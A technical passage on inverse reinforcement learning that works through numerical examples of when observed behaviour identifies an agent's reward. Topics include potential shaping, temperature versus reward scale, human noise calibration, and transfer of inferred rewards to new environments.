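The equivalence test detects the problem without solving for a new policy. If the bonus came from a potential h, the two "stay" actions would require h(A) − 0.5h(A) = 1 and h(B) − 0.5h(B) = 0, so h(A) = 2 and h(B) = 0. The reward for switching from A would then have to rise by 2, but the bonus raises it by only 1.

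The distortion is larger for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.9, the v = 0 rewards still give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, because the soft value is zero in both states and discounting it has no effect. The bonus of 1 in A now changes these probabilities to about 0.93 and 0.24.

A bonus c(s) is harmless exactly when a single potential h satisfies

c(s) = h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a]

for every action a. The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of h over the next states must be the same for every action available in s. In the two-state environment, staying in A leads to A and switching leads to B. This forces h(A) = h(B), and only constant bonuses qualify.

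A constant bonus c always satisfies the condition when the agent collects it at every step forever, with h = c/(1 − γ). Some environments allow other bonuses too. Suppose a nurse alternates between weeks of day shifts and weeks of night shifts, whatever she does at work. Extra pay of c for every night week does not change how she works, because she cannot influence when she receives it. The potential h is c/(1 − γ²) in night weeks and γ times that in day weeks. If she could swap shifts, the bonus would affect her behaviour. More generally, a bonus leaves the policy unchanged if it depends only on something that evolves independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather.

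### Potential shaping in ordinary reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, before these results about inference, for agents without an entropy bonus. Designers use it to help an agent learn when rewards are rare, for example when a robot receives a reward only at the end of a long route. A potential can supply feedback along the way without changing which route is best. Papers usually write the added term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so their Φ is −h.

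Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies of ordinary agents in every environment. Cao and colleagues note that it does not describe all the rewards behind a given policy of an ordinary agent when the environment is fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the complete condition for that case. A new reward R₂ keeps the same optimal actions if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

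E[ R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s') | s,a ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ is the optimal value under the new reward. The inequality lets a designer cut the reward of any suboptimal action by any amount, because an ordinary agent never takes it anyway. A soft-optimal agent does take such actions, and only potential shaping preserves all their probabilities at a given temperature, apart from changes that leave the average reward of each action the same.

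*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues) proves the shaping theorem for agents with an entropy bonus. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward lowers the soft Q-function and the soft value by Φ(s) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The value of every other policy also falls by Φ(s), so a policy within ε of the best attainable value under the shaped reward is also within ε of the best under the original reward. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

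They illustrate the result in a small maze with goals in the two bottom corners, at a temperature of 1/3 and with γ = 0.99. They took the soft value function from an agent that had solved one task and used it as the potential for the other. The shaped reward looked quite different from the original, but its soft-optimal policy led to the same corner as the original's. In further experiments, shaping made learning faster.

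### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, behaviour also leaves undetermined any change to R(s,a,s') that keeps its average over s' the same for every state and action. I call this next-state redistribution; Skalse and colleagues call it S'-redistribution.

Suppose an action wins a prize with probability 0.25 and otherwise wins nothing. Adding 3 to the reward for winning and subtracting 1 from the reward for losing leaves the average unchanged, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The change doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent maximises an expected total. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value, because it never enters the average.

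Skalse and colleagues prove that, at a known temperature, the soft-optimal policy identifies a reward R(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Allowing for different temperatures as well, two pairs are equivalent if and only if

R₂(s,a,s') = (α₂/α₁) R₁(s,a,s') + h(s) − γh(s') + ρ(s,a,s')

for some potential h and some ρ whose average over s' is zero for every state and action.

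The proof starts from the soft Q-function. At a known temperature, Q determines the average reward of each action in each state, because E[R(s,a,s')] = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] and V follows from Q. Rewards with the same Q can therefore differ only in how they distribute that average across next states (next-state redistribution). The policy determines Q only up to an added function of the state, and adding such a function to Q corresponds to potential shaping of the reward.

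When rewards depend on the next state, a change can preserve the policy without having the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), contrary to what Adamczyk and colleagues claim. A redistribution such as the one in the prize example preserves the policy but is never a shaping term. If it were, its average h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a] would be zero for every action, and the earlier argument about different potentials would force h to be zero everywhere.

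Skalse and colleagues observe that requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out next-state redistribution and, in most environments with random transitions, some potential shaping, because h(s) − γh(s') varies with the next state. This is true of each change by itself, but combining the two still allows every potential. Shaping the reward with h(s) − γh(s') and then averaging the result over s' adds the term h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a] from the general theorem, so all n free numbers remain.

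### Boltzmann-rational agents

Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent, which ignores later entropy bonuses, determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, exactly as a maximum-entropy policy does. But a given policy is consistent with a different set of rewards under each model.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the best action in a state has an ordinary Q-value equal to the state's value. The rewards behind a policy π are therefore

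R(s,a) = α log( π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s) ) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

where v is the ordinary optimal value. For the same v, this differs from the soft-optimal formula by −α log max_b π(b|s), which is a bare bonus. An observer who assumes the wrong model therefore makes the bare-bonus error, unless the bonus happens to be harmless in that environment.

In the two-state example, the policy's Boltzmann-rational rewards with v = 0 are 0 for staying in A, −1.386 for switching from A, and 0 for both actions in B. A soft-optimal agent with these rewards would stay in A 75 per cent of the time and in B 57 per cent of the time, compared with 80 and 50 per cent under the original policy. Later entropy bonuses draw the agent towards B, as they drew the agent towards the right door in the earlier example.

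### Terminal states

Many tasks end, as games do. Skalse and colleagues model the end as a terminal state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is zero. Because this state always leads back to itself, shaping changes each of its rewards by (1 − γ)h(s). The potential h must be zero there to keep those rewards at zero, so each terminal state leaves one fewer free number in the choice of h.

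Terminal states also create an exception to the harmlessness of constants. Adding 1 to every reward before the end, but not after it, is a bare bonus, and it encourages an agent to prolong the task. Suppose an agent can finish or wait at each step, with reward 0 for either, α = 1 and γ = 0.5. Once the agent finishes, it receives neither rewards nor entropy bonuses. The soft value V before finishing satisfies

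V = log( 1 + exp(0.5V) )

so V is about 0.96, and the agent finishes with probability 0.38 at each step. If both actions pay 1 instead, that probability falls to 0.22. The potential that equals 1 before the end gives the harmless version of this change. It adds 1 to the reward for finishing but only 0.5 to the reward for waiting, since waiting leads to a state with potential 1.

Adding a constant to every reward still leaves the policy unchanged in a task that ends, if the agent cannot influence when it ends, as in a game with a fixed number of rounds.

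### Finite horizons, unseen states and continuous spaces

When a task lasts exactly T steps, both the policy and the reward may depend on the step t. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding formula:

R_t(s,a) = α log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s')|s,a]

Here v_T is the reward for the agent's final state. If the observer knows this reward, one number per state remains free at each of the T steps. The potential that connects two rewards that produce the same policy at the same temperature and share this final reward also varies with the step and is zero at the end.

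The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Someone who only watches the agent learns nothing about its policy in states it cannot reach from where it starts. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards for transitions out of those states can take any values, in addition to the changes already described. Since a soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, it will eventually visit every reachable state, given enough fresh starts. The environment and the starting states therefore determine which states go unseen, whatever the reward.

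The result for continuous states and actions in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also holds over several steps. It covers undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards, with entropy defined relative to a fixed measure on the actions. At a given temperature, two rewards lead to the same distribution over state-action paths if and only if they differ by a shaping term, except on a set that the agent visits with probability zero. The shaping potential can vary from step to step and is zero after the last one. For agents with different temperatures, the same condition applies to the rewards after each is divided by its agent's temperature.

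All soft-optimal agents in the same environment with the same starting distribution agree on which sets have probability zero, because each gives every action a positive probability density. If two rewards instead produce the same density at every state and action, they must differ by a shaping term everywhere.

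## Why behaviour cannot separate temperature from reward scale

A potential shaping term contains the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so two rewards that differ by such a term may stop being equivalent when the environment changes. The rescaling by α₂/α₁ involves neither, so an observer cannot find the temperature by watching the agent in more environments.

The argument has three premises:

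1. The agent maximises expected discounted reward plus α times entropy, with the same α in every state.
2. If a reward R is a candidate, so is kR for every positive number k.
3. The observer sees only the agent's behaviour.

If a reward R and temperature α fit the behaviour, so do kR and kα for any k > 0, because multiplying both by k multiplies the agent's whole objective by k and leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds for any transition probabilities and any γ, so observing the agent in more environments cannot rule out any positive temperature.

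The temperature α has the same units as the reward R, because probabilities and entropies have no units. Converting a reward from euros to cents therefore multiplies both the reward and the temperature by 100, and the agent acts as before.

An observer who assumes the wrong temperature recovers a reward scaled by the wrong constant factor, which ranks all policies correctly. The error matters when someone combines the reward with a quantity that has its own scale, such as a temperature. Suppose an agent with α = 3 prefers one action to another by odds of 4 to 1. An observer who assumes α = 1 infers a reward gap a third of the true size. A new agent that pursues this inferred reward at α = 3 will prefer the action by odds of only 1.6 to 1.

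### When part of the reward is known

The reward and temperature cannot be rescaled together if the observer already knows enough about the reward to fix its scale. Suppose an agent takes one action four times as often as another in the same state, both actions lead to the same future, and the observer knows that the first action's reward is 10 higher. The reward gap equals the temperature α times the log odds, so α = 10/ln 4 ≈ 7.21.

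The condition about the future is essential. In the two-state example, the agent also stays in A by odds of 4 to 1, but staying and switching lead to different states. With γ = 0.5, the formula for the reward gives

R(A, stay) − R(A, switch) = α ln 4 − 0.5( v(A) − v(B) )

If the observer knows that the left side is 10, a temperature of 7.21 fits when v(A) = v(B). A temperature of 1 fits when v(B) is 17.2 higher than v(A), and every other positive temperature fits with some other difference between v(A) and v(B).

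Knowing the gap in B as well removes the ambiguity. The agent stays in B half the time, so the log odds there are zero and

R(B, stay) − R(B, switch) = 0.5( v(A) − v(B) )

Adding the two equations eliminates v, so α ln 4 equals the sum of the two gaps. For example, if the gaps are 10 and −4, α = 6/ln 4 = 4.33. More generally, a known comparison between rewards fixes α if potential shaping cannot change that comparison and the same comparison between log probabilities is not zero.

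Knowing the reward of one action in each state is not enough to separate temperature from reward scale. Economists often set that reward to zero, which Kang describes as fixing the location of the reward. The scale remains undetermined, because multiplying zero by any k still gives zero. A known nonzero reward would not help either. If action A has a reward of 10 and the agent chooses it four times as often as B in a one-step choice, then B has a reward of 10 − 1.39α, where the temperature α can be any positive number.

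A known reward for the agent's final state can determine α, but only with some knowledge of the rewards before it. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 makes a last move towards one of two exits, which give rewards of 10 and 0 on the next step. It chooses the better exit with odds of 4 to 1. If both moves have the same immediate reward, α = 9/ln 4 = 6.49. If the immediate rewards are unknown, a lower temperature also fits, provided that the move to the better exit has the lower immediate reward.

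This escape route exists in every problem with a fixed number of steps. Let g be the known final reward. For any positive k, the running reward

kR(s,a) + (1 − k)( g(s) − γE[g(s')|s,a] )

at temperature kα yields the same policy as R at temperature α. It comes from multiplying every reward by k, including the final one, and then shaping with the potential (1 − k)g, which brings the final reward back from kg to g.

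With people, money can supply the known comparison. Suppose a 2-euro rise in the train fare lowers a traveller's odds of taking the train over the bus from 4:1 to 2:1, and has no later effects. If one euro counts as one unit of reward, α = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.89 euros. At the old fare, the train was worth 4 euros more to the traveller than the bus, net of fares. Because these figures are in euros, they do not show whether this traveller cares more about the journey than someone to whom a euro matters less.

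### The scale parameter in economics

In the economists' model, α is the scale of the random shocks to the decision-maker's rewards. Rawat and Rust include this scale when they derive the softmax, but leave it out of the list of unknowns when they discuss identification. In that discussion, the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q-values, which amounts to measuring reward in units of the shock scale.

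Reward can sometimes be measured in another unit. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who treat the server's reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and use the serves to infer what players believe about their chances. Because a win is worth 1, a temperature estimated with this reward would be measured in games won.

The usual convention becomes a problem when researchers compare groups. A coefficient in a logit model is the weight that people give to some feature, such as travel time, divided by the scale of their shocks. If every coefficient is twice as large in one group as in another, the first group may care twice as much about every feature, or its choices may be half as noisy. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in a 1993 article in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They fit both data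 sets with shared preferences and a free ratio of scales, then test whether this model does significantly worse than one with separate coefficients for each group. Testing whether the scales are equal makes sense only if the model with shared preferences is not rejected.

### Two agents with the same reward

If two soft-optimal agents share a reward, their behaviour also reveals the ratio of their temperatures, α₁/α₂. Suppose the first prefers an action by odds of 4 to 1 and the second by 2 to 1, and either choice leads to the same future. The reward gap between the choices is then α₁ ln 4 = α₂ ln 2, so α₁/α₂ = ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5.

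When the futures differ, the observer needs a comparison that shaping cannot change. In the two-state example, α times the sum of the log odds of staying in A and in B equals the sum of the two reward gaps, and the potential cancels out of that sum. The original agent, with α = 1, stays with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, so its log odds sum to 1.386. A second agent with the same reward and α = 0.5 stays with probabilities of about 0.951 and 0.451, which give a sum of 2.773. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.5, the correct ratio of the second agent's temperature to the first's. Using the log odds in A alone would give 0.47, because the two agents value the future differently.

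The ratio of the two agents' temperatures, α₁/α₂, can almost always be recovered from their behaviour. If the agents share a reward, α₁ log π₁ and α₂ log π₂ differ by a shaping term. If two different ratios satisfied this condition, dividing each version by its α₂ and subtracting would show that log π₁ is itself a shaping term. The reward would then also be a shaping term, and both agents would act as if every reward were zero. Their policies would be identical at all temperatures, so any ratio would fit.

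Observing the second agent gives no information about the potential, because shaping the shared reward changes neither agent's policy. Each additional agent with the same reward would reveal another temperature ratio but would not constrain the potential.

### Measuring how noisily people choose

One person who gives several kinds of feedback can be treated as several agents. Someone teaching a robot may demonstrate a task, compare two recordings or press a stop button, and may be more careful at one of these than at another. Researchers model each kind of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds this way, including corrections and numerical ratings. If all of a person's feedback follows the softmax rule and reflects the same reward, it reveals how noisy each kind is relative to the others, but not the overall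 noise level.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrate the temperature by asking a person to pursue a reward the researchers already know, then finding the temperature that best accounts for the person's choices. Their rationality coefficient β equals 1/α for comparisons and for decisions to stop a robot. In their formulas for demonstrations, later entropy always has a weight of 1, so 1/β is the temperature of the choice rule and matches α only when both equal 1.

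Their simulations used grids of coloured cells, with rewards that depended on the colours. They fitted the temperature using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more pieces to infer an unknown reward from a grid of 1,000 candidates. They measured how much true reward a robot would lose by acting on the probability-weighted average of the candidates. When the simulated person chose very noisily, losses were much smaller with the fitted temperature than with a default of 1, and close to those with the true temperature.

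Ghosal and colleagues explain why assuming too low a temperature did more damage than assuming one that was too high. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any assumed temperature. But if the person picks an option worth c less than the best one, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−c/α), where α is the assumed temperature. When c is 2, this bound is 0.14 at a temperature of 1 and about 2 in a billion at 0.1. If the assumed temperature is low enough, a single mistake is therefore enough to make the method reject the true reward.

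These losses are consistent with the scaling argument, under which a wrong temperature only rescales the reward. The inference method used a fixed list of candidates, so it could not freely rescale them. It also had very little data, so the assumed noise level strongly affected how much weight it gave each choice.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour does not follow the softmax rule for the true reward. Fitting a temperature helped when the person undervalued the future or attended mainly to extreme rewards, but not when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones. Even where it helped, a model of the actual bias often did much better. At a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax model fitted a short-sighted person's behaviour almost perfectly. However, the candidate rewards fitted about equally well, so the method could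 not identify the true one.

The noise level also affects which question a robot should ask. Demonstrations, which let the person choose among all possible routes, were the most informative feedback from precise simulated people, but comparisons were more informative from noisy ones. In one test, the choice temperature was 10 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping and 0.1 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons, and much of the harm from the wrong temperatures came from the robot choosing worse questions.

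In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards, using deliberately slippery controls. For each reward, the researchers fitted the temperatures to data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations and did not worsen inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose its own questions. The study supports the method, but with so few participants and one kind of task, it does not establish how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

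The researchers supplied every reward in the study, so the calibration rewards and the rewards to be inferred were in the same units. A person pursuing their own goals has no such scale, and calibrating on a game with points does not show how many points a goal outside the game is worth. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to make someone adopt a given reward. They suggest that one could instead fit the temperature to ordinary feedback by averaging over the possible rewards. By the scaling argument, the fitted temperature would depend on how large the researcher assumed rewards to be.

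### Sampling temperature

So far the agent has acted according to the policy that maximises its objective. A user can also change how random the agent is after training, by raising each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The number τ is the sampling temperature. At τ = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling.

In a one-step problem, squaring the probabilities has the same effect as halving α, because π is proportional to exp(R/α). In a sequential problem the two differ:

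| Policy in the two-state example | Probability of staying in A | Probability of staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, α = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Original, squared and renormalised | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| Soft-optimal for the same reward at α = 0.5 | 0.951 | 0.451 |

Squaring sharpens the choice between the old Q-values, which include large entropy bonuses for later steps. Halving α also changes the Q-values. With less weight on entropy, B loses more value than A, so the agent leaves B more often. As α approaches zero, the probability of staying in B also approaches zero, whereas it remains 0.5 at every sampling temperature.

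An observer who takes a sampled policy for one trained at temperature ατ recovers, up to shaping, the true reward plus

−ατ log Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/τ)

This bare bonus usually distorts the reward, here by adding 0.193 to both actions in A and 0.347 to both in B. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the behaviour, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The same distinction matters for language models, whose training usually adds a reference policy.

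### Temperatures that vary by state

An agent might also choose more carefully in some states than in others. Rawat and Rust mention a model by Matějka and McKay in which softmax choices arise because information about the options is hard to obtain. If it is harder to obtain in some states than in others, the temperature would differ between them.

Suppose the agent maximises reward plus α(s) times its entropy in each state. The rewards behind a policy are then

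R(s,a) = α(s) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

for any function v and any positive function α(s). The proof for a single temperature carries over, because the entropy bonus in a state still multiplies only that state's log probabilities.

If temperature can vary between states, reward gaps in different states are not comparable. Suppose an agent makes one-step choices between two actions, and chooses the better one at odds of 4 to 1 in one state and 2 to 1 in another. With a single temperature, the first reward gap is twice the second. If the temperature is 1 in the first state and 4 in the second, the gaps are 1.39 and 2.77, so the second is twice the first. Similarly, a taxi driver who picks routes almost at random late at night may not care which one she takes, or may care as much as usual but be tired.

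Within each state, an observer can still infer the order of the Q-values without knowing the temperature, as long as it is positive. If there are at least three actions, the observer can also infer the ratios between the gaps in Q-values. To compare the sizes of these gaps across states, the observer needs a known reward gap in each state, or a reason to think that the temperature is constant.

### When the decision rule is unknown

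The observer may not know whether the agent follows a softmax rule. People forget, procrastinate and misjudge probabilities, and their mistakes follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both a person's reward and their way of making decisions.

A person can be modelled as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer who knows the person's complete policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward.

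Behaviour does not determine even the sign of the reward. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so it produces the same policy from −R as p does from R. For a soft-optimal agent, this is the scaling argument with k = −1. An agent that minimises −R − αH behaves exactly like one that maximises R + αH, and we can rule out the first only by assuming that the agent maximises.

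Armstrong and Mindermann consider rescaling a reward by a positive number unproblematic because it keeps the order of preferences, whereas reversing the reward's sign turns the best outcome into the worst. They also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to a helper that knows nothing about the person's reward. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

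A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue as follows:

- Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
- Some absurd pairs need barely more than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
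- The sign-reversed version of any pair needs only two extra minus signs.

A sensible account of a person has to specify much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The other steps depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. But choosing such a language does not look reasonable unless one already knows the answer. The problem of the reversed sign does not depend on the conjecture.

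Some researchers hope to derive a model of human error from the limits of human computation, treating biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

A more promising reply is that an approximately correct model may be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. This does not refute the theorem, because someone still has to judge which model is better, and observed behaviour cannot show which one is while the reward is unknown.

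People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest. Researchers can also calibrate with a known reward, which lets them see how a person turns a reward into actions. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision rule and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

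For an artificial agent, the observer may be able to use more than behaviour, because the developers know which objective they used in training and what value of α they set. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what such access can add. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

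Two short programs could produce Alice's choice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the program can tell which version of Alice is playing, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A brain has no labelled variables, so an observer with complete access to its workings would still have to work out what each part represents.

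## When the environment or discount changes

The two-state example shows how rewards that produce the same policy can produce different ones when the environment changes. At a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the rewards with v(A) = 0 and those with v(A) = 2 produce the same policy (v(B) is 0 in both). If a fault then sends the agent to B whichever action it takes in A, the choice in A no longer affects the future, so the agent compares only the immediate rewards. The reward for "stay" is 1.386 higher than for "switch" under the first set of rewards, but only 0.386 higher under the second, so the two agents now choose "stay" with different probabilities.

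| Setting | First reward: stay in A, in B | Second reward: stay in A, in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.5 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 |
| Both actions in A lead to B, γ = 0.5 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.595, 0.571 |
| Original transitions, γ = 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.595, 0.731 |

To see where the disagreement comes from, let R₂ = R₁ + h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a], and write γ̃ and Ẽ for the discount factor and the expectation in the new setting. Adding and subtracting γ̃Ẽ[h(s')|s,a] gives

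R₂(s,a) = R₁(s,a) + ( h(s) − γ̃Ẽ[h(s')|s,a] ) + ( γ̃Ẽ[h(s')|s,a] − γE[h(s')|s,a] )

The first bracket is a shaping term in the new setting, so it has no effect there. The second agent therefore acts as if its reward were R₁ plus the last bracket, which I call the leftover. The "stay" action in A used to lead to a state with h = 2, but in the faulty environment it leads to one with h = 0. The leftover is −1 for this action and 0 for every other action.

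If two reward-temperature pairs are equivalent, multiplying both temperatures by the same number keeps them equivalent, because the condition depends on the temperatures only through their ratio α₂/α₁. Setting two different temperatures to the same number breaks the equivalence, unless the rewards are themselves shaping terms. For example, the v = 0 rewards at temperature 1 are equivalent to the tripled rewards at temperature 3. If the second agent's temperature drops to 1, it stays in A with probability 0.99 and in B with probability 0.385.

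### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

The example assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, so "stay" still receives 0.777 under the second reward when it leads to B. This assumption is why the example seems to conflict with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. Their shaping term, h(s) − γh(s'), depends on the state the agent reaches, so it changes when the transitions do. With that term, a "stay" action that ends in B would receive a shaping term of 2 instead of 1, and the second agent would still choose it with probability 0.80.

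Rewards that depend on the next state have a different weakness, called next-state redistribution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward is 1 for any move with a rightward component, −1 for any with a leftward component and 0 otherwise. Another is −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either rightward diagonal, 1 for straight left, −2 for either leftward diagonal and 0 otherwise. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. Once the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward prefers right and an agent with the second prefers left.

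| What changes | If the reward is R(s,a) | If the reward is R(s,a,s') |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Shaping can alter behaviour | Redistribution can alter behaviour, shaping cannot |
| Discount factor | Shaping can alter behaviour | Shaping can alter behaviour, redistribution cannot |

### The worst case

Skalse and Abate prove that a single observed policy does not guarantee successful transfer. For rewards R(s,a,s'), if the new environment's transitions differ for at least one action in one state, some rewards that the observer cannot tell apart have different optimal policies in that environment. The same is true when the discount factor changes, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects which state comes next.

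The STARC distance between two rewards compares how they rank policies by expected return, and runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. For every observed policy, however small the change in transitions or discount, some pairs of candidate rewards have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new setting.

Their three-state example shows how a small change in the discount factor can have a large effect. From the first state, the agent can go to the last state directly or through a middle state. Adding 0.9X to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting X from the reward for leaving it has no effect at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89, it raises the detour's return by 0.01X. If X is 1,000, the increase is 10, which at a temperature of 1 multiplies the odds of taking the detour by about 22,000.

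This result depends on the size of X, which the observer's data do not limit. The proof can therefore add enough undetectable reward to outweigh everything else. A limit from another source would restore the intuition that small changes have small effects. If the potential h varies by at most W across states, and the new transitions move at most a share δ of the probability for any action, the leftover is at most γδW. If the discount factor changes instead, the leftover varies between actions by at most |γ̃ − γ|W. A known limit on the size of the rewards would supply such a W, because bounded rewards imply bounded soft values. Skalse and Abate note that their framework also allows an analysis restricted to certain rewards, such as simple or sparse ones.

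The result about discount factors doesn't need rewards that depend on the next state, as the three-state example shows. The proof about transitions does, because it works by redistribution, and its conclusion can fail for rewards R(s,a). If the agent's actions don't affect the next state either before or after the change, all shaping terms are functions of the state alone, and an inferred reward predicts behaviour perfectly even though the transitions differ. But if even one potential leaves a term that changes behaviour in the new environment, an observer can add any amount of that potential, and the worst-case distance is again 1. This happens in the faulty environment, where with v(A) = 10 the agent would choose "stay" in A with probability 0.026 instead of 0.80.

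### Assuming the wrong transitions or discount

An observer can also be wrong about the setting in which the agent acted. Skalse and Abate prove that an inferred reward can then have different optimal policies from the true one, whatever setting it is later used in. If the observer assumed the wrong discount factor, the value used later must differ from the assumed value, the actual value, or both. If it differs from the assumed value, rewards that the observer considers equivalent can have different optimal policies. If it differs from the actual value, agents whose rewards have different optimal policies in the later setting could have behaved identically, so no inference from their behaviour can be right about all of them. The same argument works for transitions, again with rewards that depend on the next state.

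If the observer assumes the wrong discount, the true reward may not be among the candidates. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 has the rewards with v(A) = 2 in the two-state example, and the observer assumes γ = 0.9. The observer would need v(A) = 10 to match the true reward for staying in A, and v(B) = 0 to match the true reward for staying in B. The reward for switching from A would then be 8.39, but the true one is 0.39.

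Skalse and Abate also prove that no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, even if the error in the transitions or discount is tiny. The bound is half the maximum distance because a guess may lie midway between two opposite rewards. The proof relies on the same unlimited potentials, so the bound describes the worst case rather than a typical error. Skalse and Abate still find it troubling, because researchers often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which discount produced a given policy.

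### What transfer to any environment requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer must know the true reward R(s,a) up to an added constant for the inferred reward to work under new transitions and new safety constraints.

For soft-optimal agents with a known temperature, any non-constant error D(s,a) in the inferred reward changes behaviour in some environment. If D varies between actions in some state, it changes behaviour in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. If D varies only between states, it changes behaviour in an environment where the agent can choose which of those states to visit.

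An observer can also mistake a constraint for part of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study agents that must keep certain expected costs below fixed limits. They show that such an agent acts exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward includes a penalty for those costs. For instance, a delivery driver whose employer caps average fuel use behaves like one who dislikes burning fuel. An observer who ignores the cap can fit the driver's behaviour perfectly, but will wrongly expect the driver to keep saving fuel after the employer lifts the cap.

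If the agent's actions have any influence on the next state, behaviour in one environment cannot identify the reward well enough to guarantee transfer to another. It leaves one number per state undetermined, and changing these numbers is always harmless only if they all change by the same amount. Other changes can give rewards that produce the same policy in the first environment but different policies in a second, so an observer who also sees behaviour in the second can rule some candidates out.

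### Identifying the reward from two environments

In the two-state example, suppose that the observer knows α = 1 and sees the agent choose "stay" in A with probability 0.595 after the fault. Both actions now lead to B, so the log odds of 0.386 equal the reward gap. In the original environment, this gap was ln 4 − 0.5(v(A) − v(B)), so

v(A) − v(B) = 2(1.386 − 0.386) = 2

The observer can now calculate all four rewards up to a common constant.

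Cao and colleagues prove when this works in general. Let two agents share a reward R(s,a) and a known temperature α. They may be the same person before and after a change. The first agent acts with transitions P and discount factor γ, and has policy π and soft value V. The second acts with P̃ and γ̃, and has policy π̃ and soft value Ṽ. The formula for the reward applies to both:

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a]

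R(s,a) = α log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s')|s,a]

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

α log( π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ) = γE[V(s')|s,a] − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s')|s,a] − ( V(s) − Ṽ(s) )

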